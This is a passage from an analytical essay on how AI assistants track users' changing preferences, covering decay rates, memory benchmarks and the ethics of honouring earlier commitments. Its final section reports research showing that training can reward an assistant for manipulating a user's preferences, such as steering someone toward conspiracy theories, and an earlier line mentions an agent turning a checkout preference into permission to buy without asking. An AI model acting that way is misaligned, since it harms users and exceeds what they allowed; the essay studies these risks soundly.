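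Giving old evidence less weight also works badly for seasonal preferences. Suppose the train user likes early trains in winter, because she hates arriving in the dark, and later ones in summer. At three bookings a week, a forgetting factor of 0.95 reduces her winter choices to 2% of their weight within half a year, so the assistant has to relearn her winter preference every November. It would do better to keep separate beliefs for winter and summer. Lu and colleagues say that when drift recurs, the task is to find the best-matching old concept quickly. Current memory systems have difficulty with this. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, Vinayaka (2026) tested the memory store Mem0, which correctly answered 10 of 17 questions about facts that had changed once, but only 4 of 17 about facts that had changed and then changed back.

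Vinayaka's main experiment compares the harm from forgetting too much with the harm from forgetting too little. Each memory had a label such as "current" or "superseded", and the system removed those labelled outdated before a language model answered. With correct labels, this raised accuracy by 19 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. With half of the labels wrong, it lowered accuracy by about 18 points. A further test with Claude Haiku 4.5 separated two kinds of error. At an error rate of 20%, filtering still raised accuracy by 18 points if the errors kept stale facts, but by only 5 if they dropped current ones. At 40%, it raised accuracy by 11 points in the first case and lowered it by 3 in the second. This is likely because a model given both the old and the new value can often pick the right one, but it can't recover a value that is missing.

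A builder can turn this asymmetry into a rule. Deleting a belief makes sense only if

P(stale) > L / (L + K)

where L is the cost of losing the belief if it is true and K is the cost of keeping it if it is stale. If forgetting a real penicillin allergy is a hundred times worse than avoiding penicillin for no reason, the threshold is 99%. Even at a change rate of 20% a year, the belief wouldn't reach it for more than 20 years.

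An assistant needs to keep outdated beliefs out of present decisions, but it can often do so without deleting them. Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, describe a system that keeps every observation in an archive and decides for each question which ones the model may use. It leaves out a user's old employer when the question is about her current one, but includes it when the question is about her career. In tests with one model, leaving replaced facts active lowered accuracy by 23 to 33 points, and preventing the system from reusing set-aside entries lowered it by 3 to 9.

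### A separate rate for each kind of belief

Evidence about an allergy should decay at a different rate from evidence about a travel plan. The table applies the formula above to five beliefs, each with an assumed rate of change. The clue is the same in every case and is ten times more likely to appear if the fact has changed than if it hasn't.

| Belief | Assumed change rate per year | Chance of being stale after six months | The same chance after the clue |
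|---|---|---|---|
| Is allergic to penicillin | 1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Never flies, for the sake of the climate | 3% | 1.5% | 13% |
| Would pay ten euros more for a direct train | 10% | 5% | 35% |
| Can manage stairs and short connections | 20% | 11% | 54% |
| Is planning a trip to Italy | 80% | 55% | 93% |

If the assistant used 20% for everything, it would give the allergy only a 33% chance of still being real after five years, while at 1% the question about the lift would raise its doubt about the stairs to just 5%. General dispositions belong near the top of the table because Salamanca (2018), in *The Dynamic Properties of Economic Preferences*, found that patience and attitudes to risk change so slowly that they can seem stable over a few years.

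Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, compared separate decay rates with a single rate in a system that stores facts about a user in an adapter. They tested whether the system could recall facts about 15 simulated users while the facts were valid and say it didn't know once they had expired. Average accuracy across five kinds of fact was 0.60 with separate rates and 0.48 with a single rate. But accuracy on long-lived facts was higher with the single rate, at 0.57 compared with 0.39. Facts in the adapter share storage, and each new fact imposed its decay rate on older facts stored in the same place, so a note about lunch could make the system forget someone's profession sooner. Giving long-lived facts their own storage raised their recall from 33% to 70%. A list of dated entries avoids this problem because each entry can have its own rate.

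*Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) sorts facts into eleven categories, with half-lives from 4 days for logistics to 19 days for identity and relationships. These half-lives help rank memories for retrieval, but builders shouldn't read them as the probability that a fact is still true. If they were, the 6-day half-life for preferences would mean that fewer than one in a thousand preferences last two months. On the paper's own test, removing the category-specific decay from one version of the system lowered its pass rate from 73% to 66% and raised the rate of outdated facts from 8% to 16%.

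Other results in the same paper are less favourable. A simpler version without categories or decay, which only replaced old values, expired past events and hid retracted facts, gave about as many correct answers as the full system, although it made up answers twice as often. On BEAM, a test built by other researchers, the full system answered 131 of 280 questions correctly, and a version with all such rules switched off answered 135. Most of the failures traced in the paper came from an overly broad replacement rule that deactivated facts that were still current. So the case for separate rates rests more on the arithmetic than on large gains in tests, and a builder should use them only with a way to recover facts the system has set aside.

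A handful of categories of belief is probably enough. When Mullick and Tüzün compared different numbers of categories by merging them step by step, correct answers on BEAM rose from 118 with one category to 133 with seven, then stayed about level with more. Putting a belief in the right category matters more than having many categories. *Caching for the Future* (2026) has a fallback rule for memories that its language model can't classify. The rule gives any text containing the word "today" a useful life of two hours, so it would give "I found out today that I'm allergic to penicillin" only two hours.

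Even a correct category gives only a first estimate of how long a fact will stay true. In Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's simulated data, the content of a fact explained only 36% of the variation in how stable it was, because the same fact lasts longer for some users than for others. The assistant can refine its estimate using the user's own history. Suppose half of all users have a 5% chance of changing a certain preference each year and the other half have a 35% chance, for an average of 20%. If regular confirmation shows that one user has kept the preference for three years, the chance that she belongs to the stable half rises from 50% to 76%, and the assistant should lower its estimate of her yearly chance of changing it from 20% to about 12%.

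## Recognising changes the user never announces

In early August, the train user asks her assistant which exercises are safe three weeks after a knee operation. Anyone who knows that changing trains often means climbing stairs will now doubt the entry from January, "cheapest fare, fine with changes". A drift detector would ignore the question, because she is neither accepting nor rejecting a train.

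Such a question can tell the assistant as much as weeks of observation. At the change rate assumed earlier for practical constraints, a six-month-old belief that she can manage changing trains has an 11% chance of being out of date. If 70% of people who tolerated changing trains before a knee operation don't tolerate it in the weeks afterwards, learning about her operation raises that chance to 73%. From her reactions to bookings alone, the assistant would need about 20 proposals, or nearly seven weeks, to reach the same figure, assuming her acceptance rate had fallen from 90% to 70%.

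From the question, the assistant can also roughly date the change and see which other beliefs may need checking, such as how much luggage she can carry. However, the 70% has to come from general knowledge about knees and stations, since her booking history can't supply it. Language models have plenty of this knowledge, but tests from 2026 show that they often don't apply it to their beliefs about a user.

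### Conflicts about one attribute and conflicts that spread

Chao and colleagues call this situation an implicit conflict: a later remark makes an earlier belief false without denying or mentioning it. Their definition has two conditions. Let v be the value that an earlier message supports for some attribute a of the user, such as how she gets to work, and let K be general knowledge about the world. The first condition is that the new message m, together with K, rules out v:

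m, K ⊨ ¬v(a)

The second condition is that no message since the earlier one has explicitly negated or corrected v, or marked it as outdated. "I no longer cycle to work" counts as an explicit correction, even if the user says it casually.

In the simpler kind of implicit conflict, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user says he lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities in his new apartment in Portland. Both remarks are about where he lives, though he never says he has left Seattle. The train user would create such a conflict if she said she had paid extra to stay in one seat all the way to Lyon and would do it again.

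In a propagated conflict, a change in one attribute makes a belief about another attribute false. Chao and colleagues give the example of a user who says they cycle to work every day and, months later, asks how to recover from a broken leg. The first message is about commuting and the second is about health, and the user never connects them. The knee operation is also a propagated conflict.

"Rules out" is a strong condition, and everyday remarks seldom meet it. In another of the researchers' examples, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by relentless dry heat. This is meant to show that the user has left Portland, but they could be on holiday in Arizona. The assistant should become less sure of the address without replacing it. A probability expresses this better than a logical formula. The same is true of the knee operation,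 since some people can climb stairs again within weeks.

### Noticing a change and acting on it

Chao and colleagues built STALE, a set of 400 scenarios published in May 2026, to test whether language models notice such conflicts. Half of the scenarios contain a conflict about one attribute, and the other half contain a propagated conflict. Language models wrote both remarks in each scenario, and at least one researcher reviewed every scenario. Each remark appears in its own short conversation, and the two conversations are placed among 48 unrelated ones. The model being tested has to read about 150,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel.

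The researchers asked three questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all. For a cyclist with a broken leg, they would first ask directly whether the user still cycles to work. Next, they would request a new scenic cycling route to the office, as if nothing had happened. Finally, writing as the user, they would ask for the best way to get to a meeting at the office the next day, without mentioning the bicycle or the leg.

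The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the project's code page, *STALE and CUP-Mem*.

| Model | One attribute: direct question | One attribute: old state presupposed | One attribute: ordinary request | Propagated: direct question | Propagated: old state presupposed | Propagated: ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
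| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5 | 10 | 42.5 | 21 | 9 | 36.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best plain model by a wide margin. When both remarks concerned one attribute, it recognised 92% of the changes if asked about them directly. But it resisted only 30% of the requests that presupposed the old state. Propagated conflicts were harder for all four models. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) also found that models often described a conflict in a user's memories correctly without asking the question that would have changed their recommendation.

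A model can sometimes be right to go along with a false premise. If the train user wrote "book me the usual connection with two changes", her request would be new evidence that she still accepts changing trains, and a good assistant might book it. Chao and colleagues avoid part of this problem by having a third person ask ("Since the user enjoys their daily commute ..."), though a model may still assume that this person knows something it doesn't. The low scores matter because many everyday requests, such as "The usual to Lyon, please", presuppose an old state. Most models in the table would probably go along with that request without mentioning her knee.

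The scores on ordinary requests are less certain than the others. Another language model graded the answers, and on a sample of 240 it agreed with human graders 96% of the time. But it rejected 7 of the 42 answers to ordinary requests that people accepted, and accepted none that people rejected, so the true share of good answers could be about a fifth higher. Luck may also have made some scores too high. On propagated conflicts, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 36.5% of ordinary requests correctly but only 21% of direct questions. Chao and colleagues infer from such results that recognising a change and adapting to it rely on partly independent mechanisms. But a model might recommend a taxi to the meeting whether or not it had registered the broken leg. Running the same requests without the conversation history would show how often this happens.

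A more serious limitation is that all 400 scenarios contain a change, so STALE measures missed changes but not false alarms. A model that answered every direct question with "that may be out of date" would pass all 400 of those questions, even though it would be too annoying to use as an assistant.

The researchers also looked inside two Qwen models to measure how much attention they gave to one passage while processing another. While processing the conversation that contained the news, the models gave little attention to the older conversation it contradicted. While processing the final question, they gave clear attention to both, and when they handled an ordinary request correctly, they tended to give the newer conversation relatively more weight. The analysis used at most 20 scenarios per group and can't establish a cause, but it fits the low scores. If the model doesn't connect the broken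 leg with cycling when it reads about the leg, it has to make the connection when a later request arrives, and a request that mentions only cycling does little to prompt that connection.

### An outdated answer among the options

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) follows simulated users for six months. A program records each user's preferences and the links between them, such as from diet to choice of restaurant. Occasionally it generates a life event that changes two to five linked preferences at once. The user mentions the event in a short conversation without stating the new preferences, and the program then generates later conversations from the updated record. Li and colleagues therefore know exactly what changed, when, and why, unlike researchers who work with real conversations.

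The test has 4,245 questions about 360 such users, with histories averaging 163,000 tokens. Each question offers five replies to the user's latest message, each suited to a different value of one preference. If the preference has changed, one of the replies suits its earlier value. In one example, a restaurant owner going through a breakup likes to be comforted with stories. Her restaurant then burns down and is rebuilt, and she wins a heritage award. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a "confidence jolt". The correct reply is a three-step plan, and the outdated one is a story.

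It's debatable whether a fire and an award would make someone prefer plans to stories, so the researchers checked whether people could infer the new preference. Three annotators saw the old preference and what the user had written about the event, then chose among the five values. The majority picked the intended one in 87% of 60 cases. This shows that most questions have a defensible answer, but the 87% isn't a human score for the whole test, because the annotators didn't have to find the event in six months of conversation or judge the replies.

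In the November 2026 version, Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models, answering 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Li and colleagues conclude that remembering what a user said and knowing what she wants now are separate capabilities, and that the models they tested lack the second.

### How strong the evidence is

The scores below 20% don't support this conclusion, because they result from how the researchers selected the questions. They kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without seeing the history, and 9.4% of the candidates passed. This removes questions that a model could answer from the replies alone, but it also favours questions on which a plausible guess is wrong. A model that ignored the history and guessed as those five models did would score 0%, not 20%. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also scored below 20%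 on preferences that hadn't changed (15.4% and 13.3%). When the researchers also accepted questions that only three or four of the five models had got wrong, average accuracy rose by 12 points.

All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 points on average (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.2). If the models' main problem were a failure to update, they should have done much better on unchanged preferences. Most of the difficulty must therefore come from something both kinds of question require, such as finding the relevant remarks or matching them to a reply.

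The outdated reply provides more direct evidence. If a model's errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% of them would fall on the outdated one. The average was 29.2%, and all 25 models were above 25%. Suppose some errors come from holding on to the old preference and the rest are spread evenly. Then a share q of the errors comes from holding on, where

q + (1 − q) × 0.25 = 0.292

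This gives a q of about 6%. With the looser selection of questions, the outdated reply accounted for 54% of the errors, and q would be 39%. So models consistently favour the old preference, but how strongly depends heavily on which questions the researchers keep. The 25% baseline is also only an approximation. A language model wrote the other wrong replies to contrast as much as possible, so the outdated one may sound more natural, and models may favour it even without the user's history. The rate at which they choose it without that history would be a better baseline.

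With the looser selection, models also scored only 2.5 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, even though more than half of their errors were choosing the outdated reply. Models that can't work out the current preference probably choose the reply that fits the old one, when they would otherwise have chosen another wrong reply. The outdated reply would then change which errors models make more than how many they make. The kind of error still matters to the train user, who would notice a random mistake sooner than an outdated booking.

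Another experiment tests the failure to update more directly. For 200 questions about changed preferences, the researchers cut the history down to the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference, typically about 5,000 tokens in total. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% with the short history and 28.5% with the full one, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0% and 63.5% respectively. Neither model did better when it no longer had to search. But when the researchers added one sentence in which the user states the change, accuracy rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well.

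These models evidently had access to the relevant conversations but often didn't infer that the user had changed. Missing the change wasn't their only problem, since GPT-6 Astra got about half of the questions wrong even when the change was stated explicitly.

### Length, wording and search

To find out what makes the task hard, Li and colleagues also tested models on a separate set of shorter histories, where the questions came within two weeks of the last mention of a preference instead of at least a month later. Models scored 31.4% on unchanged preferences, compared with 28.9% in the longer histories, but the gap between changed and unchanged preferences was wider, at 5.7 points instead of 2.9. The two sets contain different questions, so the comparison is rough, but long histories alone don't explain the failure.

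Clearer wording hardly helped. The researchers rewrote the conversations so that users either stated their preferences plainly or only hinted at them. Average accuracy was 27.9% with plain statements and 26.4% with hints. The one added sentence had a much larger effect, perhaps partly because the experiments used different models. But plain wording also makes the old preference as clear as the new one, while the added sentence shows that the new one has replaced the old.

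The new preference was also less hidden than the design suggests, because later conversations follow the updated record and often express it. About two thirds of the mentions of either preference were of the new one. The models didn't benefit from this, and in two of the three sets of histories they were more accurate when the old preference was mentioned more often. In many cases, then, the models had to do more than infer a preference from an event. They had to recognise that the event explained why the user's earlier and later remarks conflicted, and they failed to do so.

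A memory system that searches old conversations may not even find the event. The researchers replaced the full history with the ten messages that best matched the question in a standard keyword search. Claude Opus 4.5's score on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, while ten messages drawn at random would have included it for 22.1%. Like the note about the knee operation, such a conversation only weakly matches a later request about something else.

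Asking models to take notes didn't solve the problem either. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read the relevant conversations, wrote notes with an instruction to record changed preferences, and then answered from the notes. They scored 21.5% and 42.0%, worse than when they answered directly from the conversations.

### How often an event changes what someone wants

Most events change little about a user, so an assistant that doubted every related belief whenever the user mentioned an event would often doubt beliefs that were still correct. To make their simulation realistic, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, listed six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated each one on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later they rated the same six again. The researchers counted an event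 as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the ratings moved by at least three points. Of 470 events that had taken place or were under way, 17.5% met this criterion.

This is the closest thing so far to a measurement of how often everyday preferences change after an event. It implies that a single preference on such a list has between a 6% and 15% chance of a large change, leaving aside events that moved only one rating or all six. Most preferences stayed roughly the same, even when people themselves picked the ones an event might affect.

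The true rate may be lower, because some of the change in ratings is noise. If each rating had a 5% chance of jumping three points at random, about 3% of events would meet the criterion even though nothing had changed. If the chance were 13%, noise alone would produce the whole 17.5%. That much noise seems unlikely for ratings two weeks apart, but it could be checked using the ratings of people whose plans fell through.

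A planned new experience is also much milder than an operation, so the assistant can't use one probability for all events. It has to estimate how likely a particular event is to make a particular belief out of date. For a knee operation, the estimate might be 70% for her preference about changing trains, 30% for her preference about aisle seats, and practically zero for her preference about the quiet carriage. These estimates will be rough, but they stop a single remark about her health from casting doubt on most of what the assistant knows about her.

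### Newer models

Most of these scores come from models that newer ones have replaced. *The Memory Trust Gap* (September 2026) still gives 55.2% as the best result on STALE. That score comes from a model Google released in February, so it is a poor guide to what the strongest models of December 2026 can do. The *HorizonBench* results for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are more recent, but they differ too much to indicate a general level for current models.

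Another test from September 2026 suggests that the problem persists even within a single conversation. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) tested 16 models on Chinese and English dialogues in which the user's latest message implicitly conflicts with something said earlier. Without special instructions, the models properly handled 19.8% of these conflicts on average, and Claude Opus 4.8 handled 28%. When asked to label each message as an implicit conflict, an explicit revision or normal dialogue, Claude Opus 4.8 found 40% of the conflicts. Models often labelled the conflicts they missed as normal dialogue. Because the dialogues are short, the difficulty lies in noticing that two remarks conflict.

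Scores are much higher when a model has a good written memory and the test doesn't depend on one well-hidden remark. In August 2026, *PersonaMem-v3* reported that GPT-5.5 with a written memory scored 79.9% on a test that also tracks the use of outdated information. The model's "outdated rate" was still 25.7%.

### Real conversations

Language models invented all the users in STALE and *HorizonBench*. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from 2,500 real conversations in WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT logs mentioned earlier. A model extracted lists of facts and preferences from these conversations, and annotators then checked them. Other models had to reproduce the lists, update them after a new conversation, find the right entry for a request, and use it in a reply.

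Real users often reveal things about themselves indirectly, and models differ widely in how well they notice. GPT-4.1 mini found 55% of what users had stated directly but only 0.3% of what they had implied. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 54% of what they had stated and 47% of what they had implied, but it had an advantage because it had also written the first draft of the answer key.

GPT-5.2 scored highest on updating, with an F1 score of 0.78 out of 1. When two human annotators did the task independently, their lists matched each other with a score of only 0.84. The best model was therefore not far below the level at which people agree, and much of the remaining gap may reflect unclear cases. Xiao and colleagues instead see a performance ceiling that even the strongest models don't break through.

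The update test is also less realistic than the rest of *AlpsBench*. The original conversations are real, but GPT-5.2 wrote the new ones that contain the updates, and human annotators checked them. GPT-5.2 also scored highest on this test. The test measures how well models revise a list when new information arrives, but its changes are synthetic too, so it can't show how real people reveal that they have changed.

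Real logs also contain fiction, which simulated users rarely write and which an assistant can mistake for fact. Someone who writes "I can hardly walk since the operation" may be drafting a short story or playing a character. *AlpsBench* tests whether models keep such material separate from facts about the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 84% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 30%. An assistant that readily infers changes from passing remarks would often make this mistake unless it first worked out who the remark was about.

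### What simulated users leave out

In a simulation, the program sets when the user changes, and a language model generates a plausible change. In *HorizonBench*, a model generates both the event and the preference that follows from it, so another model may find the answer by relying on the same stereotypes, for example that a new chief executive wants short, direct advice. Li and colleagues tested whether Claude models had an advantage on questions generated by a Claude model, but the models scored 4.8 points lower on those questions than on the others. This comparison would not detect stereotypes that all language models share. Real people often react to events in unexpected ways. After a knee operation, for example, some travellers will prefer to change trains because sitting still for four hours hurts more than walking between platforms.

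Simulated users also express themselves more tidily than real ones. In *PERMA*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this for ten simulated users by leaving out details and adding sudden changes of subject, slang, switches of language and inconsistent wishes. One user, for example, asks for the week's biggest conference and then finds it too crowded. They also rewrote requests in the style of real WildChat users. They point out that many implicit signals in real conversations are situational and are weak evidence of what a person wants in the long run. A test in which nearly every hint reflects a real change rewards an assistant for treating every hint as a change.

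Changes are probably far more common in these tests than in ordinary use. In *HorizonBench*, 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed, and in STALE every scenario involves a change. By contrast, we assumed above that only 11% of practical constraints would have changed after six months. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with Bing Copilot and ChatGPT, found that individual users changed their behaviour comparatively little over time. It examined what people used the assistants for, though, and someone can keep making the same requests while wanting different answers. Still, an assistant tuned to do well on the tests could doubt far too many of its beliefs about real users.

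The tests also concentrate on changes with a clear trigger. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that STALE leaves out repeated changes and gradual drift that no remark sets off. *PersonaMem-v3* gives an idea of what this omits. It followed 1,554 cases of lasting engagement with a category of interest. The interest faded in 13% of cases, and a new one grew in 8%. Someone who slowly loses interest in hiking may never say anything that a model could recognise as a change. To detect this kind of drift, the assistant still depends on statistics and the age of its evidence.

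Studies with real users would avoid these problems, but they need a lot of time or a lot of people. For *CAPTURE* (2026), a system meant to tell real changes of preference from planted false memories, 40 participants talked to an assistant in four to six sessions over two to three weeks. If 20% of beliefs go stale each year, a belief has a 1.3% chance of going stale in three weeks. Researchers following one such belief per participant would expect to see about one change in every two studies of this size.

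## Deciding whether a new wish should replace an old one

Once the assistant has good reason to think the train user no longer tolerates changes of train, it still has to decide whether to revise the January entry, leave it alone, or keep it and add an exception for one occasion, person or period. Her trip with her father called for an exception tied to a person. The knee operation is harder to classify because in August nobody knows whether stairs will hurt for eight weeks or permanently.

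### How long an exception should last

Whether the assistant revises the entry or adds an exception, it should look for a direct train for the next booking. The choice affects only what it books in October or next spring. So it can act on the new wish now without deciding yet how long the wish will last.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25% of people in her position never want to change trains again after such an operation. Of the other 75%, half are back to their old habits after eight weeks and 90% after sixteen. If the assistant let the exception expire after eight weeks, it would go back to cheap connections while 62.5% of these users still needed direct trains. If it waited sixteen weeks, 32.5% would still need them.

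The right time to switch back also depends on how bad each mistake is. If a painful trip is as bad for her as losing 30 euros, and an unnecessary direct train costs her 20 euros, the assistant should book direct trains while the probability that she needs them is above 20 / (20 + 30), or 40%. With these numbers, the exception should end between the eighth and the sixteenth week.

This assumes that the assistant learns nothing in the meantime. If she is still turning down changes of train in week sixteen, the probability that her new wish is permanent rises from 25% to 77%, and the assistant should revise the January entry.

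### Keeping exceptions out of the standing picture

Some exceptions are easy to recognise because the user labels them. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant that helps plan a game night for someone who normally spends forty dollars on snacks. The assistant applies "only sixty tonight" to the current task and saves "usually forty" in the user's lasting profile. It saves something there only if a separate decision model is at least 80% confident that the user has explicitly described something permanent about their own life or has asked for it to be remembered. Only an explicit correction can replace a saved fact.

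The rule worked in a recorded session, and in a later one the assistant still gave forty dollars as the usual budget. But this was an easy case because the user had labelled both amounts. Wang and colleagues also cite a test of 80 questions about past conversations, in which Jarvis scored 4.19 out of 5 and a competing system scored 1.45. That test measures recall, not whether the assistant can tell exceptions from habits. The rule can also preserve outdated wishes. The train user never explicitly corrects the January entry, so an assistant that followed the rule would keep "fine with changes" indefinitely.

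Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, try to handle unlabelled evidence as well. They study "persona drift", in which a model gradually loses track of what a user has told it, and argue that a system must decide whether each new observation should revise its picture of the user, leave it as it is, or stay isolated from it. Their system, CORE, holds a probability for each possible value of a preference. It estimates how relevant a new message is to that preference, how ambiguous it is, and how far it conflicts with the current belief. It then commits the evidence to the lasting picture, defers it as unresolved, or ignores it. If v is a possible value of the preference, the update is

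new probability of v ∝ old probability of v × exp(g × Δ(v))

Here Δ(v) measures how strongly the message supports v, and g, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that support counts. When the system defers or ignores a message, g is 0. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 80% to "cheap" and 20% to "direct", and a message arrives for which Δ is 2 higher for "direct" than for "cheap". The probability of "direct" rises to 65% if g = 1 and to 40% if g = 0.5, and it stays at 20% if the system defers the message.

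Without such control, exceptions add up. If each trip with her father multiplied the odds of "direct" by 1.5, eight trips would raise the probability of "direct" from 20% to about 86% unless her other bookings pushed it back down. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a more dangerous case, in which a preference for fast checkout gradually becomes permission to buy things without asking.

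To test CORE, Zhang and colleagues built PERSIST, whose main test set has 1,200 simulated dialogues of about 13 turns. Each dialogue first establishes some preferences, then adds vague or passing hints, and finally puts pressure on the user's stated commitments, such as through urgency or appeals to authority. CORE respected the established preference in 80.8% of cases, and the best competing method did so in 71.9%. When the researchers removed CORE's ability to commit, defer or ignore, the share of unsupported changes it accepted rose from 11.3% to 22.9%.

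CORE's advantage was smaller when the evidence was reliable. On another set of dialogues, its belief was correct in 71.7% of cases where reliable evidence changed or confirmed a preference, compared with 68.8% for the same competitor. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from resisting unreliable evidence, not from tracking real changes in preferences.

A separate test covered reversals. When a user clearly announced a lasting change, CORE switched to the new preference at once, giving it a probability of 58% that rose to 82% over two more turns. When the user was tentative at first, CORE deferred the remark and switched after a confirmation, which raised the probability from 43% to 66%. But a deferred remark leaves the belief unchanged, so the new preference probably stood near 43% before the user said anything, and an old preference with such a narrow lead is easy to overturn.

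CORE also keeps no lasting record of deferred evidence. If the train user asks about lifts in July and about seats near the door in September, the system may defer both remarks and never combine them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CORE's caution may delay adaptation when people express a change weakly. They also acknowledge that PERSIST doesn't determine when a real user has changed.

A builder can measure directly how often exceptions displace lasting preferences. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LifeFuse-Mem*, call this failure "temporary overwrite". They first check which lasting facts a system has learned, then give it conflicting temporary instructions, and finally ask about the lasting facts again:

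retention = facts right both before and after / facts right before

If a system learned 80 of 100 preferences and later still gives 60 of those 80 correctly, its retention is 75%. Retention should exclude the other 20, because a system can't overwrite a preference it never learned.

Their own memory system divides its storage into a part that any message can change and a part reserved mainly for lasting facts. It improved retention, but the setup made the task easier. The system had labels for lasting and temporary information during training, and during the test it was told which kind each question concerned. For questions about lasting facts, 70% of an answer's score came from a copy of the memory saved before the temporary instructions arrived. This shows that separate storage can work if something else has already identified which instructions are temporary.

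A test that scores only adherence to the old preference would reward an assistant that never updates its picture of the user. *Always-On Agents* warns that preference tests treat stronger adherence as better, and finds none that rewards an assistant for not applying a lapsed preference. STALE, the test of implicit conflicts described earlier, comes close because it checks whether a model resists a request that assumes an outdated state. A good test would include lasting changes, exceptions and users who haven't changed, and penalise errors in every group.

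### Whose wish counts when the change is real

Even an assistant that classified every change correctly would have to decide whether to follow the earlier wish or the later one, a question that *Moral Change or Noise?* raises about moral preferences. In the knee example, it should clearly follow the later one. In January the user had no reason to commit herself to cheap trains whatever happened, and she would presumably have wanted the assistant to take an operation into account.

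Suppose a user asked her assistant in January to move 200 euros a month into savings and to refuse any request to withdraw the money before December. In July she asks to withdraw 600 euros. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

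Suppose a user tells an assistant in January to withhold money from her even if she later asks for it, and in July she asks for it. The argument for releasing the money is that it is hers and she has to live with the decision. She also knows things in July that she didn't know in January, and an assistant that refuses is treating her like a child. The argument for refusing is that she foresaw this request. If the assistant gives in the first time she asks, it has not provided the service she wanted, and she can never use it to protect herself from an impulse.

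Philosophers and lawyers have argued about a much graver version of this conflict. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student had described her as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if, while still competent, she had signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia.

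Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music or food, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests, which treatment would serve. Her critical interests come from the time when she could judge her life as a whole, and Dworkin held that they remain hers. On his "integrity" view, we respect people's choices because autonomy lets them shape their lives according to their own character and convictions, not only because they usually know what is good for them. Margo can no longer shape her life in this way, so her earlier decision stands. Dworkin called the right to have such a decision respected "precedent autonomy".

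In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape, since many take life one day at a time. People who sign such a document may also know little about living with dementia, and they can't revise their decision once they learn what it is like. Dresser added that if dementia breaks enough of the psychological links between Margo and the woman who signed, it is unclear why that woman should decide for Margo. Above all, she argued, letting Margo die would harm a contented patient for the sake of values she no longer holds.

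Neither Dworkin's argument nor Dresser's gives an assistant much authority over an ordinary user. For Dworkin, the old decision binds only because nobody capable of autonomy has revoked it, and a competent woman who asks for her savings in July is revoking her January commitment. His argument would support that commitment only if something had seriously impaired her judgement, which an assistant is badly placed to establish. Dresser's point about information favours the later wish whenever the user has since experienced what she had only imagined.

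A third approach is to go by what the user would endorse on reflection, with the relevant facts and enough time to think. This explains why a broken boiler seems a better reason to release the money than a late-night sale. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) offers some support for this approach by dividing preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values, all of which can be present at once. On this view, a user who wants the 600 euros in July may still be committed to saving, so the conflict is partly between preferences she holds at the same time.

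The weakness of this approach is that nobody can observe what she would endorse. An assistant that relies on its own guess can justify overruling her about almost anything. A better approach is to settle the terms when she makes the commitment. She might tell the assistant to release the money if she repeats the request 48 hours later, or immediately in an emergency. This gives her time to reflect without letting the assistant decide what she should conclude.

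### Wishes that the assistant can change

So far, the new wish has come from the user's own life. But an assistant can also influence what she wants, and Carroll and colleagues show that training may reward it for doing so. Their model extends the standard description of a system that chooses actions step by step to collect reward. Besides the state of the world, s, it includes the person's state of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which scores what the assistant does. An action a can change both the world and the person, according to the probabilities

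T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s′ and θ′ are the states after the action. If no single way of acting is best by the standards of every θ the person could reach, the model calls the situation "normatively ambiguous". Someone then has to choose whose standards count.

In the worked example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at +100. Suppose the designers judge each action by what Bob wants at that moment, and that doing nothing scores zero. Influencing him for H steps then yields

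−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

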